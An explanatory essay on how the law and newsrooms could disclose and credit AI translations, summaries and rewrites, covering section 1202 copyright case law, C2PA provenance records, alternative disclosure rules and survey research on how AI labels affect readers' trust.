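Free-software licences have similar rules. Version 3 of the GPL requires a modified program to carry prominent notices of the modification, with a relevant date. Apache 2.0 requires a notice in each changed file, while the MIT licence only requires people to keep the original copyright and licence notice. None of them requires a developer to say whether a person or an AI made the change. If an AI translates an Apache-licensed program from Python into Rust, the developer should carry the notices over. If a rewrite keeps no protected code, as Dan Blanchard maintains about the chardet rewrite, the licence does not apply to it.

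### Removing a name

American law has no general duty to add an author's name, but section 1202 of the Copyright Act restricts removing one. It protects "copyright management information", which includes a work's title, author, owner and licence terms. A person who removes this information is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that doing so will help or hide an infringement. Damages run from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a site that stripped the bylines from 100 articles could owe between $250,000 and $2.5 million. Courts have generally allowed these claims without a copyright registration, which makes them attractive to news publishers that don't register every story.

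Lower courts disagreed about altered copies, and some found a violation of section 1202 only if the copy without the author's name was identical to the original. Without that rule, almost any unauthorised version that lacked the author's name could cost its maker $2,500, and section 1202 would create a right to credit that Congress never enacted. But the rule would also let a pirate escape liability by deleting the byline and changing one word. *Beyond Infringement* (Bersh, 2026) proposes requiring identical output in claims involving language models. The programmers suing GitHub argued in their *Appellants' Reply Brief* (2025) that the statute contains no such rule, and denied that they were asking for a right of attribution.

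The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* on 16 September 2026. The programmers who sued had published open-source code on GitHub, and AI companies had trained the coding tools Copilot and Codex on it. The programmers alleged that the tools sometimes produced "essentially verbatim" copies without the authors' names or licence terms. The court held that this did not amount to removing that information, because the tools create new works that never contained it. Two claims for breach of contract remain in the case.

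The ruling does not go as far as the identical-copy rule, because it depends on whether someone removed the information from an existing copy. CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had backed GitHub, accepts that similarity can still be circumstantial evidence of removal. A pirate who deletes a byline and changes one word would probably still lose. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also welcomed the decision. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, describes it as blocking a new source of copyright liability.

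Oddly, under the court's reasoning, leaving a byline off a translation may count as removing it only if someone deletes it before translating. Suppose a rival site pastes Pike's article into a chatbot, byline included, and publishes the Spanish text without her name. The Spanish text is arguably a new work that never had a byline. But if an employee saves the article and deletes the byline before translating it, the employee has removed it from an existing copy. The published pages could be identical, and the newspaper's ordinary infringement claim is the same in both cases.

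The court refused to consider whether the AI companies had stripped names from the code while preparing their training data, because the programmers had forfeited the argument. Another case may settle that question. McDermott (2026) reports in *Second Circuit Gives Publishers Second Chance in Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* that on 4 December 2026 the Second Circuit revived two publishers' complaint against OpenAI, which a lower court had dismissed for lack of standing. The case is Raw Story Media v. OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Doe 1 v. Github*. Standing concerns only whether the publishers may sue, so the lower court still has to decide whether OpenAI removed anything unlawfully.

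Many websites give credit only through a link. The Fifth Circuit (2026) held on 27 August that a web address can count as copyright management information, but only if it clearly conveys what the statute requires. An address that contains the author's name and the title has a reasonable chance of qualifying, while a string of random characters presumably does not, even if it leads to the right page.

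### Credit in search answers

The UK has created a duty to credit sources that does not rest on copyright. On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) imposed a "publisher conduct requirement" on Google, which it had already designated as having strategic market status in general search. According to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective controls over how it uses their search content in generative AI, and must explain that use clearly. According to the British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction*, Google must also show clear attribution and an easy-to-spot link when a publisher's content appears in AI-generated results.

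This duty should cover an AI Overview that gives only the vote, the date and the name of the pool, because it arises from using the publisher's content, even if no protected expression is copied. It also covers far more than newspapers, since the CMA uses "publisher" for anyone who makes content available on the web. But it binds only one company in one country, so it doesn't apply to a resident who copies the Overview into a community newsletter and leaves out the link.

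Google also may not penalise publishers that withhold their content, for example by ranking them lower in the rest of search, according to the CMA's summary of the requirement (2026). This addresses Advocate General Szpunar's concern in Like Company v Google that blocking Google's AI can make a newspaper lose its search traffic. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply and has three more months to add a control for individual pages, so it is too early to say how visible the credits are.

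### Whether the credit is correct

A visible link is useful only if it leads to the right source. In 2023 Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang tested four AI search engines and found that, on average, citations fully supported about 52% of sentences, and about 75% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked each tool for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers chose excerpts that, when pasted into an ordinary Google search, returned the original article in the first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Some tools cited a republished copy instead of the publisher's own page.

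Newer systems have replaced all of these, and citing a page the system has just fetched is easier than identifying an excerpt, so current tools may well make far fewer mistakes.

A citation may support a sentence without showing where the sentence came from. A model can write a claim from memory and then attach a fetched page that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, a 2024 paper by Jonas Wallat and colleagues, reported that up to 57% of one model's citations were unfaithful in this sense. This doesn't hurt readers who only want to check the vote, but Pike loses credit if the link goes to a site that copied her story.

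### How a provenance record shows a transformation

The main technical standard for recording sources comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose records appear to the public as Content Credentials. A record contains a list of actions, such as "opened", "cropped", "translated" and "published", and a list of source items, which the standard calls ingredients. It gives each ingredient one of three roles:

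- a parent, which the new item is a version of;
- a component, which someone placed inside the new item, like a photograph on a page;
- an input, which someone fed to a process such as an AI model.

The IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, provides codes for how media was made. Separate codes mark items created by generative AI, existing media edited with generative AI, and media edited by people. The codes distinguish generated from transformed content but do not identify the source, which is named in the ingredient list.

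Suppose that the newspaper translates Pike's article with an AI system and Ana Ruiz revises the result. The record could look like this:

| Action | What the record adds |
|---|---|
| Opened | Parent: "Council votes to close Mill Road pool", by Ruth Pike, with a fingerprint of the English file |
| Translated | English to Spanish; the name of the AI system; the IPTC code for editing with generative AI |
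| Edited | Ana Ruiz; the IPTC code for human edits |
| Published | The newspaper's name and the date |

The fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. The newspaper's software computes one for the finished translation too, adds it to the record, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check the signature. If somebody changes 6–5 to 9–2, the fingerprints no longer match. If the English article has its own record, the Spanish article's record can include it, so a reader can trace the text back to Pike.

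A website could use these entries to generate a visible notice that discloses the AI use and credits everyone involved: "By Ruth Pike. Translated from English with AI and revised by Ana Ruiz."

A summary is harder to record than a translation. Version 2.2 of the standard, from 2025, has an action for translation but none for summarising. The newspaper could record the summary as an edit of the parent article, or as a new item with the article as an input. Each would give readers a different impression, although the text is the same.

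### Where the trail ends

A valid signature shows who vouches for a record and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not that the record is true or complete. A rival site could paste Pike's article into an AI tool, publish the translation with a record that labels it "created" and lists no ingredients, and sign that record.

Records also get lost. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube gave viewers any sign that it was not real. If a picture loses its metadata, a watermark can still point to a copy of the record in a database, but a 60-word summary has little room for a watermark.

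Crediting sources is also difficult when an answer draws on several articles. The provider can tell which five articles its software gave the model, but not which of them shaped the answer. Listing all five could credit articles that contributed nothing. The provider could remove each article in turn and see whether the answer changes, which takes five more runs. But if two articles both report the 6–5 vote, removing either one changes nothing, so the provider would credit neither. Testing every combination of the five would take 32 runs for a single answer.

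When a source reached the model only through training, there is no input document to list. Some tools can search for matching text after the model produces its output. GitHub can compare Copilot's suggestions with public code and show the matching projects and their licences. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training data, which is possible because the institute publishes that data. Both look for the same words or code, so neither would find the source if a model translated a memorised English sentence into Spanish. Someone who publishes the translation may owe the original author credit under a Creative Commons licence and have no way of finding out.

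## Which dividing line would serve disclosure best?

The most useful AI notice is probably a plain one that names what the AI did and what it worked from, such as "Machine translation of an article by Ruth Pike". A law requiring such notices would have to exempt trivial edits and would still need a separate rule for realistic pictures and voices. Lawmakers could also draw the line in four other ways, three of which EU law already uses.

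- The copyright rule requires a notice when the AI's output is a derivative work.
- The meaning rule requires one when the AI has changed what the source conveys.
- The review rule requires one unless a person contributed enough to the content or checked it.
- The audience rule requires one when people could take the content for something it is not.
- The naming rule drops the categories and requires a statement of the operation and the source.

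Suppose the newspaper publishes all six versions of Pike's article and nobody checks the AI's output. In the table, "Yes" means that the newspaper must disclose the AI use. The copyright column uses the American definition of a derivative work, and the last column gives the notice itself.

| Version | Copyright rule | Meaning rule | Review rule | Audience rule | Naming rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
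| (a) Corrected copy | No | No | Yes | No | "Grammar corrected with AI" |
| (b) Translation | Yes | Not if accurate | Yes | Probably not if accurate | "Machine translation of an article by Ruth Pike" |
| (c) Summary | Only if it keeps enough of Pike's expression | Only if it distorts or omits something important | Yes | Only if it distorts or omits something important | "AI summary of an article by Ruth Pike" |
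| (d) Novelist's style | Only if it keeps enough of Pike's expression | Probably, since the style adds mood and perhaps details | Yes | Yes on a news page, perhaps not on a humour page | "Rewritten by AI in a novelist's style, from an article by Ruth Pike" |
| (e) Dubbed audio | Yes | Not if accurate | Yes | Yes, because of the voice | "Translated by AI and spoken in a clone of Ruth Pike's voice" |
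| (f) New article | No | No answer, because there is no source to compare | Yes | Yes, if readers assume that somebody reported it | "Written by AI from a one-line prompt" |

### The copyright rule

Nobody seems to have argued for the copyright rule at length, but it has advantages. Courts have spent more than a century deciding what counts as a version of an earlier work, and publishers already track the permissions they need. The rule would also put a notice on every AI translation, which literary translators want and the EU does not require.

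It fails worst on the new article (f), which an AI wrote from a one-line prompt. The article derives from no particular work, so it would carry no notice, even though the AI may have invented the vote count.

The rule's reach also depends on how a legislature ties the notice to copyright. If publishers owe a notice only when they still need somebody's permission, the rule would not cover works that are out of copyright, works they have licensed, or articles they own. In effect, it would apply only to infringers, who are the publishers least likely to comply.

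If publishers must give a notice for anything based on an earlier work, whoever owns that work, the rule covers the newspaper's own translation and an AI-modernised Victorian novel. But someone would then have to judge how much of Pike's expression survives in a 60-word summary to decide whether readers get a notice. The answer would also vary by country, because national definitions of an adaptation differ for reasons unrelated to readers.

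### The meaning rule

The EU's marking exemption comes closest to the meaning rule, since it depends largely on whether the AI has altered the semantics of its input. The meaning rule addresses the harm to readers. It covers an edit that deletes a single "not" but exempts an accurate translation that replaces every word.

A rule that requires a notice when AI changes a text's meaning is hard to apply because someone must compare the result with the source. Readers who have only a newspaper's Spanish translation can't do that, and those who have both texts and can read them hardly need the notice. The newspaper can compare them, but an editor who found that the translation had changed the meaning would correct it rather than publish it with a label. The rule would therefore mostly produce notices for deliberate changes.

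The AI company is in no better position, because it handles too many requests to check the meaning of each answer by hand. The European Commission dealt with this by listing types of edit, and the meaning rule tends to turn into such a list when anyone applies it at scale.

### The review rule

Article 50(4) of the AI Act uses a version of the review rule for text, and some newsroom advisers favour telling readers about human checks. Trusting News, a project that helps journalists earn trust, describes trials in *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences* in which American newsrooms wrote notices for stories made with AI. It suggested that the newsrooms explain how they had used AI, why, and what human oversight they kept.

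The case for the rule is that it encourages publishers to check their texts, since a publisher that wants to avoid a label must assign someone to catch errors like the dolphin pool. It also spares publishers from arguing over whether a text counts as generated or edited.

But only the publisher knows whether a review took place. Suppose an editor has to check 40 AI summaries of 60 words each against their 400-word source articles. Reading all 18,400 words would take about 77 minutes at 240 words a minute, before any fact-checking. An editor who approves all 40 in 15 minutes has not reviewed them, yet the published pages look the same either way. Detection software cannot show whether anyone reviewed the summaries, because it only looks for machine writing.

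Russell and colleagues suggest that reporters should log their AI use as they write. They also want newspapers to collect statements about AI use from guest contributors, because opinion pieces at top papers, particularly those by guests, had high rates of detected AI writing. A regulator could inspect these logs, though their accuracy would depend on the honesty of the people who keep them.

The rule could instead measure how much a person contributed, which would treat the corrected copy (a) very differently from the new article (f). That would make the same problem worse, because the publisher would need to know who wrote each part of the draft. Under the simpler test of review, each of the six versions needs a notice only if nobody checked it, so a reader cannot tell a reviewed translation from a reviewed article that an AI wrote from scratch.

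### The audience rule

Deep-fake laws in the EU and India rely on the audience rule, and some people who study labels also support it. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* argues that labels should signal whether a change matters to audiences instead of only describing a technique. The rule deals well with cases where the other rules fail, such as the cloned voice in the dubbed version (e), which changes none of the facts. It would also cover the grainy conversion that makes this year's protest look sixty years old.

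The weakness is that audiences differ. People who know the novelist will read the novelist's version of the council article as a joke, but others will take it for a strange news report. The European Commission expects publishers to allow for children and others who are easily misled, but under paragraph 115 of its Guidelines they need not plan for people beyond their foreseeable audience. It gives a subscriber-only page and a company newsletter as examples. A spoof video in a members' newsletter might therefore need no label, even though a member could repost it publicly without the context.

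The audience rule also requires publishers to judge whether their own work will mislead people, and few will want to say that it will. Outside fact-checkers don't have this conflict of interest, but they usually check work after it is published and can cover only a small share of it.

### The naming rule

Russell and colleagues suggest a newspaper policy close to the naming rule. It sorts AI uses by operation. For example, a newspaper might allow grammar checks and style edits without disclosure, allow summaries and deeper rewrites with disclosure, and ban full article generation.

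A newspaper can follow this rule without judging meaning, authorship or what readers will believe, because it knows what it asked the AI to do. A one-line disclosure can also credit the source, which an "AI-generated" label does not.

A disclosure rule that covered every use of AI would be a burden. Suppose a newspaper publishes 50 items a day, runs an AI grammar checker on all of them, and uses AI to translate two and summarise three. Without an exemption for grammar checking, all 50 items would carry a notice, but only five of the notices would be worth reading, and readers would soon learn to ignore them all.

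An exemption for corrections solves this, but someone must again draw a line, this time between a style edit and a deeper rewrite. Mistakes matter less here than under a yes-or-no rule, though, because a newspaper that is unsure whether an edit is exempt can print "Edited for style with AI", which is true either way. Under a yes-or-no rule, the same edit gets either no notice or the same notice as an article that an AI made up.

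The naming rule fails when an accurate description leaves readers misled. "Converted to black and white with AI" accurately describes the picture of the protest, but readers could still believe that it dates from the 1960s. Realistic pictures, video and voices therefore need the audience rule as well.

### Labels about process and labels about deception

*Labeling AI-Generated Content*, a paper on MIT's website, argues that lawmakers and platforms should decide what a label is for before designing one. A label can tell people how an item was made or edited, which is the aim of the naming rule. It can also warn them that the item may mislead, as the audience rule would.

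Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared the two kinds of label in survey experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. The post had no label, a label about the picture's origin, a label about its potential to mislead, or both labels.

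Every label modestly reduced belief in the post's claim. In the first experiment, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. In the second, a label that combined AI generation with a warning about misleading content lowered it by 0.34. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 moves a typical participant from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.34 to about the 37th.

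The "AI-Generated" label alone had no significant effect on whether participants said they would share, like or comment on the post. It worked as a process label, because participants found it much more helpful than "Misleading" for understanding how the picture was made. They also took it as a hint about truth, although it described only the technique.

That habit causes trouble when the content is accurate, a case Wittenberg and colleagues did not test. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang studied 433 people who read short science texts. Disclosing AI use made correct texts less credible and false ones more credible, the reverse of what a warning should do. One experiment on science posts is not enough to show that labels generally make misinformation more credible, but it is a reason not to expect an origin label to work as an accuracy warning.

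Origin labels also do not protect people from persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants saw a label attributing the message to an expert AI model, some saw one attributing it to a human policy expert, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 points on average, and the AI label did not reduce the effect. This is less worrying than it sounds, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. But a legislature that wants to limit AI propaganda will need to do more than require authorship labels.

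### Do readers notice degrees of AI use?

Most laws that separate generated from edited content assume readers will understand the difference. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Labelling a headline "AI-generated" lowered its perceived accuracy whether it was true or false, and whether a person or an AI had written it. Participants took the label to mean that an AI had done all the work, not that the headline was false. A bare AI label on the Spanish version of Pike's article could therefore leave readers thinking no reporter had gone to the meeting.

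More specific words help somewhat. Florida State University's announcement *New Research on the Effects of AI Disclosure* describes an experiment by Patrick Merle, Mitch Krueger and Erika Schneider, in which 415 American participants read a short fashion story labeled "AI-influenced", "AI-assisted" or "AI-generated". Participants found the story most credible when the label was "AI-influenced" and least credible when it was "AI-generated". The wording made no difference to how much they trusted the news agency or blog that published it.

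These readers were attentive because the researchers had excluded the 53 of 500 recruits who could not recall the label. The test was harder than usual because a footnote mentioned all three terms, but real readers are probably less careful than survey participants who expect questions.

Other studies find smaller differences or none. *Perceptions of AI-generated news* (2025), an experiment with 997 people, found that naming an AI in the opening byline, alone or with a person, did not significantly change a story's credibility compared with a human byline. Wittenberg and colleagues found that labeling an image "generated using artificial intelligence" lowered its credibility by 0.23 standard deviations, and labeling it "edited or digitally altered" lowered it by 0.24.

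The wording of a label can also mislead. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of picture labels, describes earlier research in which people understood "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" correctly but took "Manipulated" alone to mean an intent to deceive. The AI Act itself uses "manipulated" for altered content, so a newspaper that had only restyled a picture would be unwise to copy the Act's word onto its label. The EU's optional icon for partly altered content uses a milder word. According to the law firm Freshfields, user tests in several EU countries found that icons with a text label such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice.

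There is little evidence about the label "AI-translated" in particular. Readers may judge text with that label less harshly than text labelled "AI-generated", because it implies that a human wrote the original, but that is a guess.

### What a more detailed notice costs

Telling readers which task AI performed does not remove the loss of trust that comes with disclosure. In *Feeling Iffy About Generative AI*, Mattis, Kieslich and de Vreese (2026) tested notices about different newsroom tasks with 683 people. Every notice made the news seem less trustworthy, though the size of the effect varied by task.

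Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, compared notices of different lengths in a laboratory study with 40 participants. Each person read politics and lifestyle articles with no notice, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Trust scores and decisions to subscribe were about the same with a one-line notice as with none, but both fell with a detailed notice. Participants could spend tokens to see an article's source, and they did so more often with a one-line notice and most often with a detailed one. About two thirds still said they preferred the detailed notice.

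The study's results are weaker evidence against the naming rule than they seem, because its notices were not good examples of the rule. The one-line notice for lightly edited articles said that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process", which hardly names an operation. The detailed notice listed several stages of AI help, said that a journalist had approved everything, mentioned the outlet's commitment to responsible innovation, and gave an address for reporting errors. Readers might have reacted to any of these, or just to the length. A notice like "Machine translation of an article by Ruth Pike" is as short as the first and more specific than either.

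A notice is also useful if it leads readers to check the source more often. Opening Pike's original before relying on a machine translation is a good result, even if readers trust the translation less. Publishers see this differently because they lose subscriptions when readers become more cautious.

The commercial cost may be small, at least for pictures. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 British adults the same article with either a news agency photograph or a matching AI image, with and without a credit or label. Demand for the outlet's newsletter changed little, perhaps partly because many participants paid little attention to the picture. They were poor at remembering where it came from.

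AI labels may also reduce perceived accuracy less as people get used to AI text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which surveyed a nationally representative sample of British adults, found that drawing attention to generative AI beforehand weakened the label's effect on perceived accuracy.

### What unlabelled items gain

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels made AI-generated pictures seem less authentic, as intended, but also reduced belief in the labelled posts, even when their claims were true. When only some posts had labels, the unlabelled ones seemed more authentic than before.

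*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a paper about crediting AI content on social media, describes another experiment with a similar result. People who had seen labels became more willing to accept false claims that came with human-made pictures, because they had learned to treat a missing label as a sign of truth.

Every exemption therefore has the side effect of making the exempt content more credible. How much this matters depends on what is exempt. An exemption for grammar correction covers articles that people wrote, so readers who assume a person wrote them are roughly right. The EU's exemption for reviewed text also covers articles that an AI wrote from a prompt, and readers who see labels elsewhere may well assume that a person wrote these too. The evidence for this effect comes from pictures and social media posts, and the effect could be weaker for newspaper text. It is still a reason to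 prefer a narrow exemption based on what the AI did to a wide one based on facts that readers can't see.

Publishers also have to consider what happens if readers learn about the AI use only later. In *The disclosure dilemma* (2025), an experiment with 1,500 people, an opening notice that AI had produced a public health message made the message less credible, and readers retained 17% less of it, but trust in the institution held up. Revealing the AI use afterwards substantially reduced trust in the source. In the 997-person study of news stories, late disclosure also damaged the credibility of both story and source.

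These results give honest publishers a reason to disclose early and less scrupulous ones a reason to risk not disclosing. Participants in the health study did not suspect AI use in professional-quality text when nobody mentioned it. A publisher that expects never to be caught expects to avoid both penalties, so voluntary notices will probably come mostly from publishers that already care about their reputation. A legal duty changes this incentive only if regulators can inspect records of how a text was produced.

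### Should copyright and disclosure share categories?

With a single set of categories, publishers would have to sort each item only once. It would also help authors, whose intellectual property is among the rights that the European Commission says transparency should uphold. A novelist could more easily find unauthorised AI translations of her books if each carried a notice with her name and a category that courts recognised. Courts and legislatures would not need to invent new terms, because "translation" and "adaptation" already have settled meanings in many countries.

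The two systems agree too rarely for this to work. The American category of derivative work and the EU's marking duty clearly match on only two of the six versions. Neither covers the corrected copy (a), and both cover the dubbed audio (e). They clearly conflict on the translation (b) and the new article (f). For the summary (c) and the novelist's version (d), the American answer depends on how much of Pike's expression the AI kept, which is not part of the EU test.

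Copyright's dividing line suits disclosure poorly because disclosure protects readers rather than owners. The copyright in a Victorian novel has expired, for example, but someone reading an AI-modernised version has as much interest in a notice as someone reading an AI-altered version of a recent novel.

Using the same categories for copyright and disclosure could damage both laws. A ruling that a fact-only summary is not a derivative work would be good for free discussion of the news, but it would also remove the notice from the summary. A judge who wanted readers to have the notice might stretch the category, which would give every newspaper control over summaries of its facts. Publishers would also hesitate to print "derivative work" on a page, because the phrase would be close to an admission of infringement if the owner of the original had not agreed, and leaving the notice off would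 look safer.

The better course is to use the same facts under each law but keep the legal conclusions separate. A publisher could record what the AI did and what it worked from, as provenance records already allow, and each law's own test could be applied to that record. The table assumes that a rival site made the versions without permission and that no editor has reviewed them.

| Fact in the record | Copyright | EU disclosure |
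|---|---|---|
| "Translated from English to Spanish" | The site needed permission | No mark from the provider; probably a label from the site |
| "Summarised from 400 words to 60" | Permission only if enough expression survives | Mark and label |
| "Spoken in a clone of the reporter's voice" | The voice falls outside copyright but may need the reporter's consent under other laws | Mark, and probably a label |
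| "Written from a prompt, with no source supplied" | Usually no permission, unless the model reproduced a memorised work | Mark and label |

The main objection to making sites name their sources is that this gives the copyright owner evidence for a lawsuit, so an infringer will leave the source out. A law could reduce that temptation by requiring sites to disclose only what the AI did, and leaving the source to licences and copyright law. Readers of a summary would lose a good deal, because they need the source to check what the AI left out, and the change would not help infringers much, since a site willing to hide where an article came from will probably hide its use of AI too.
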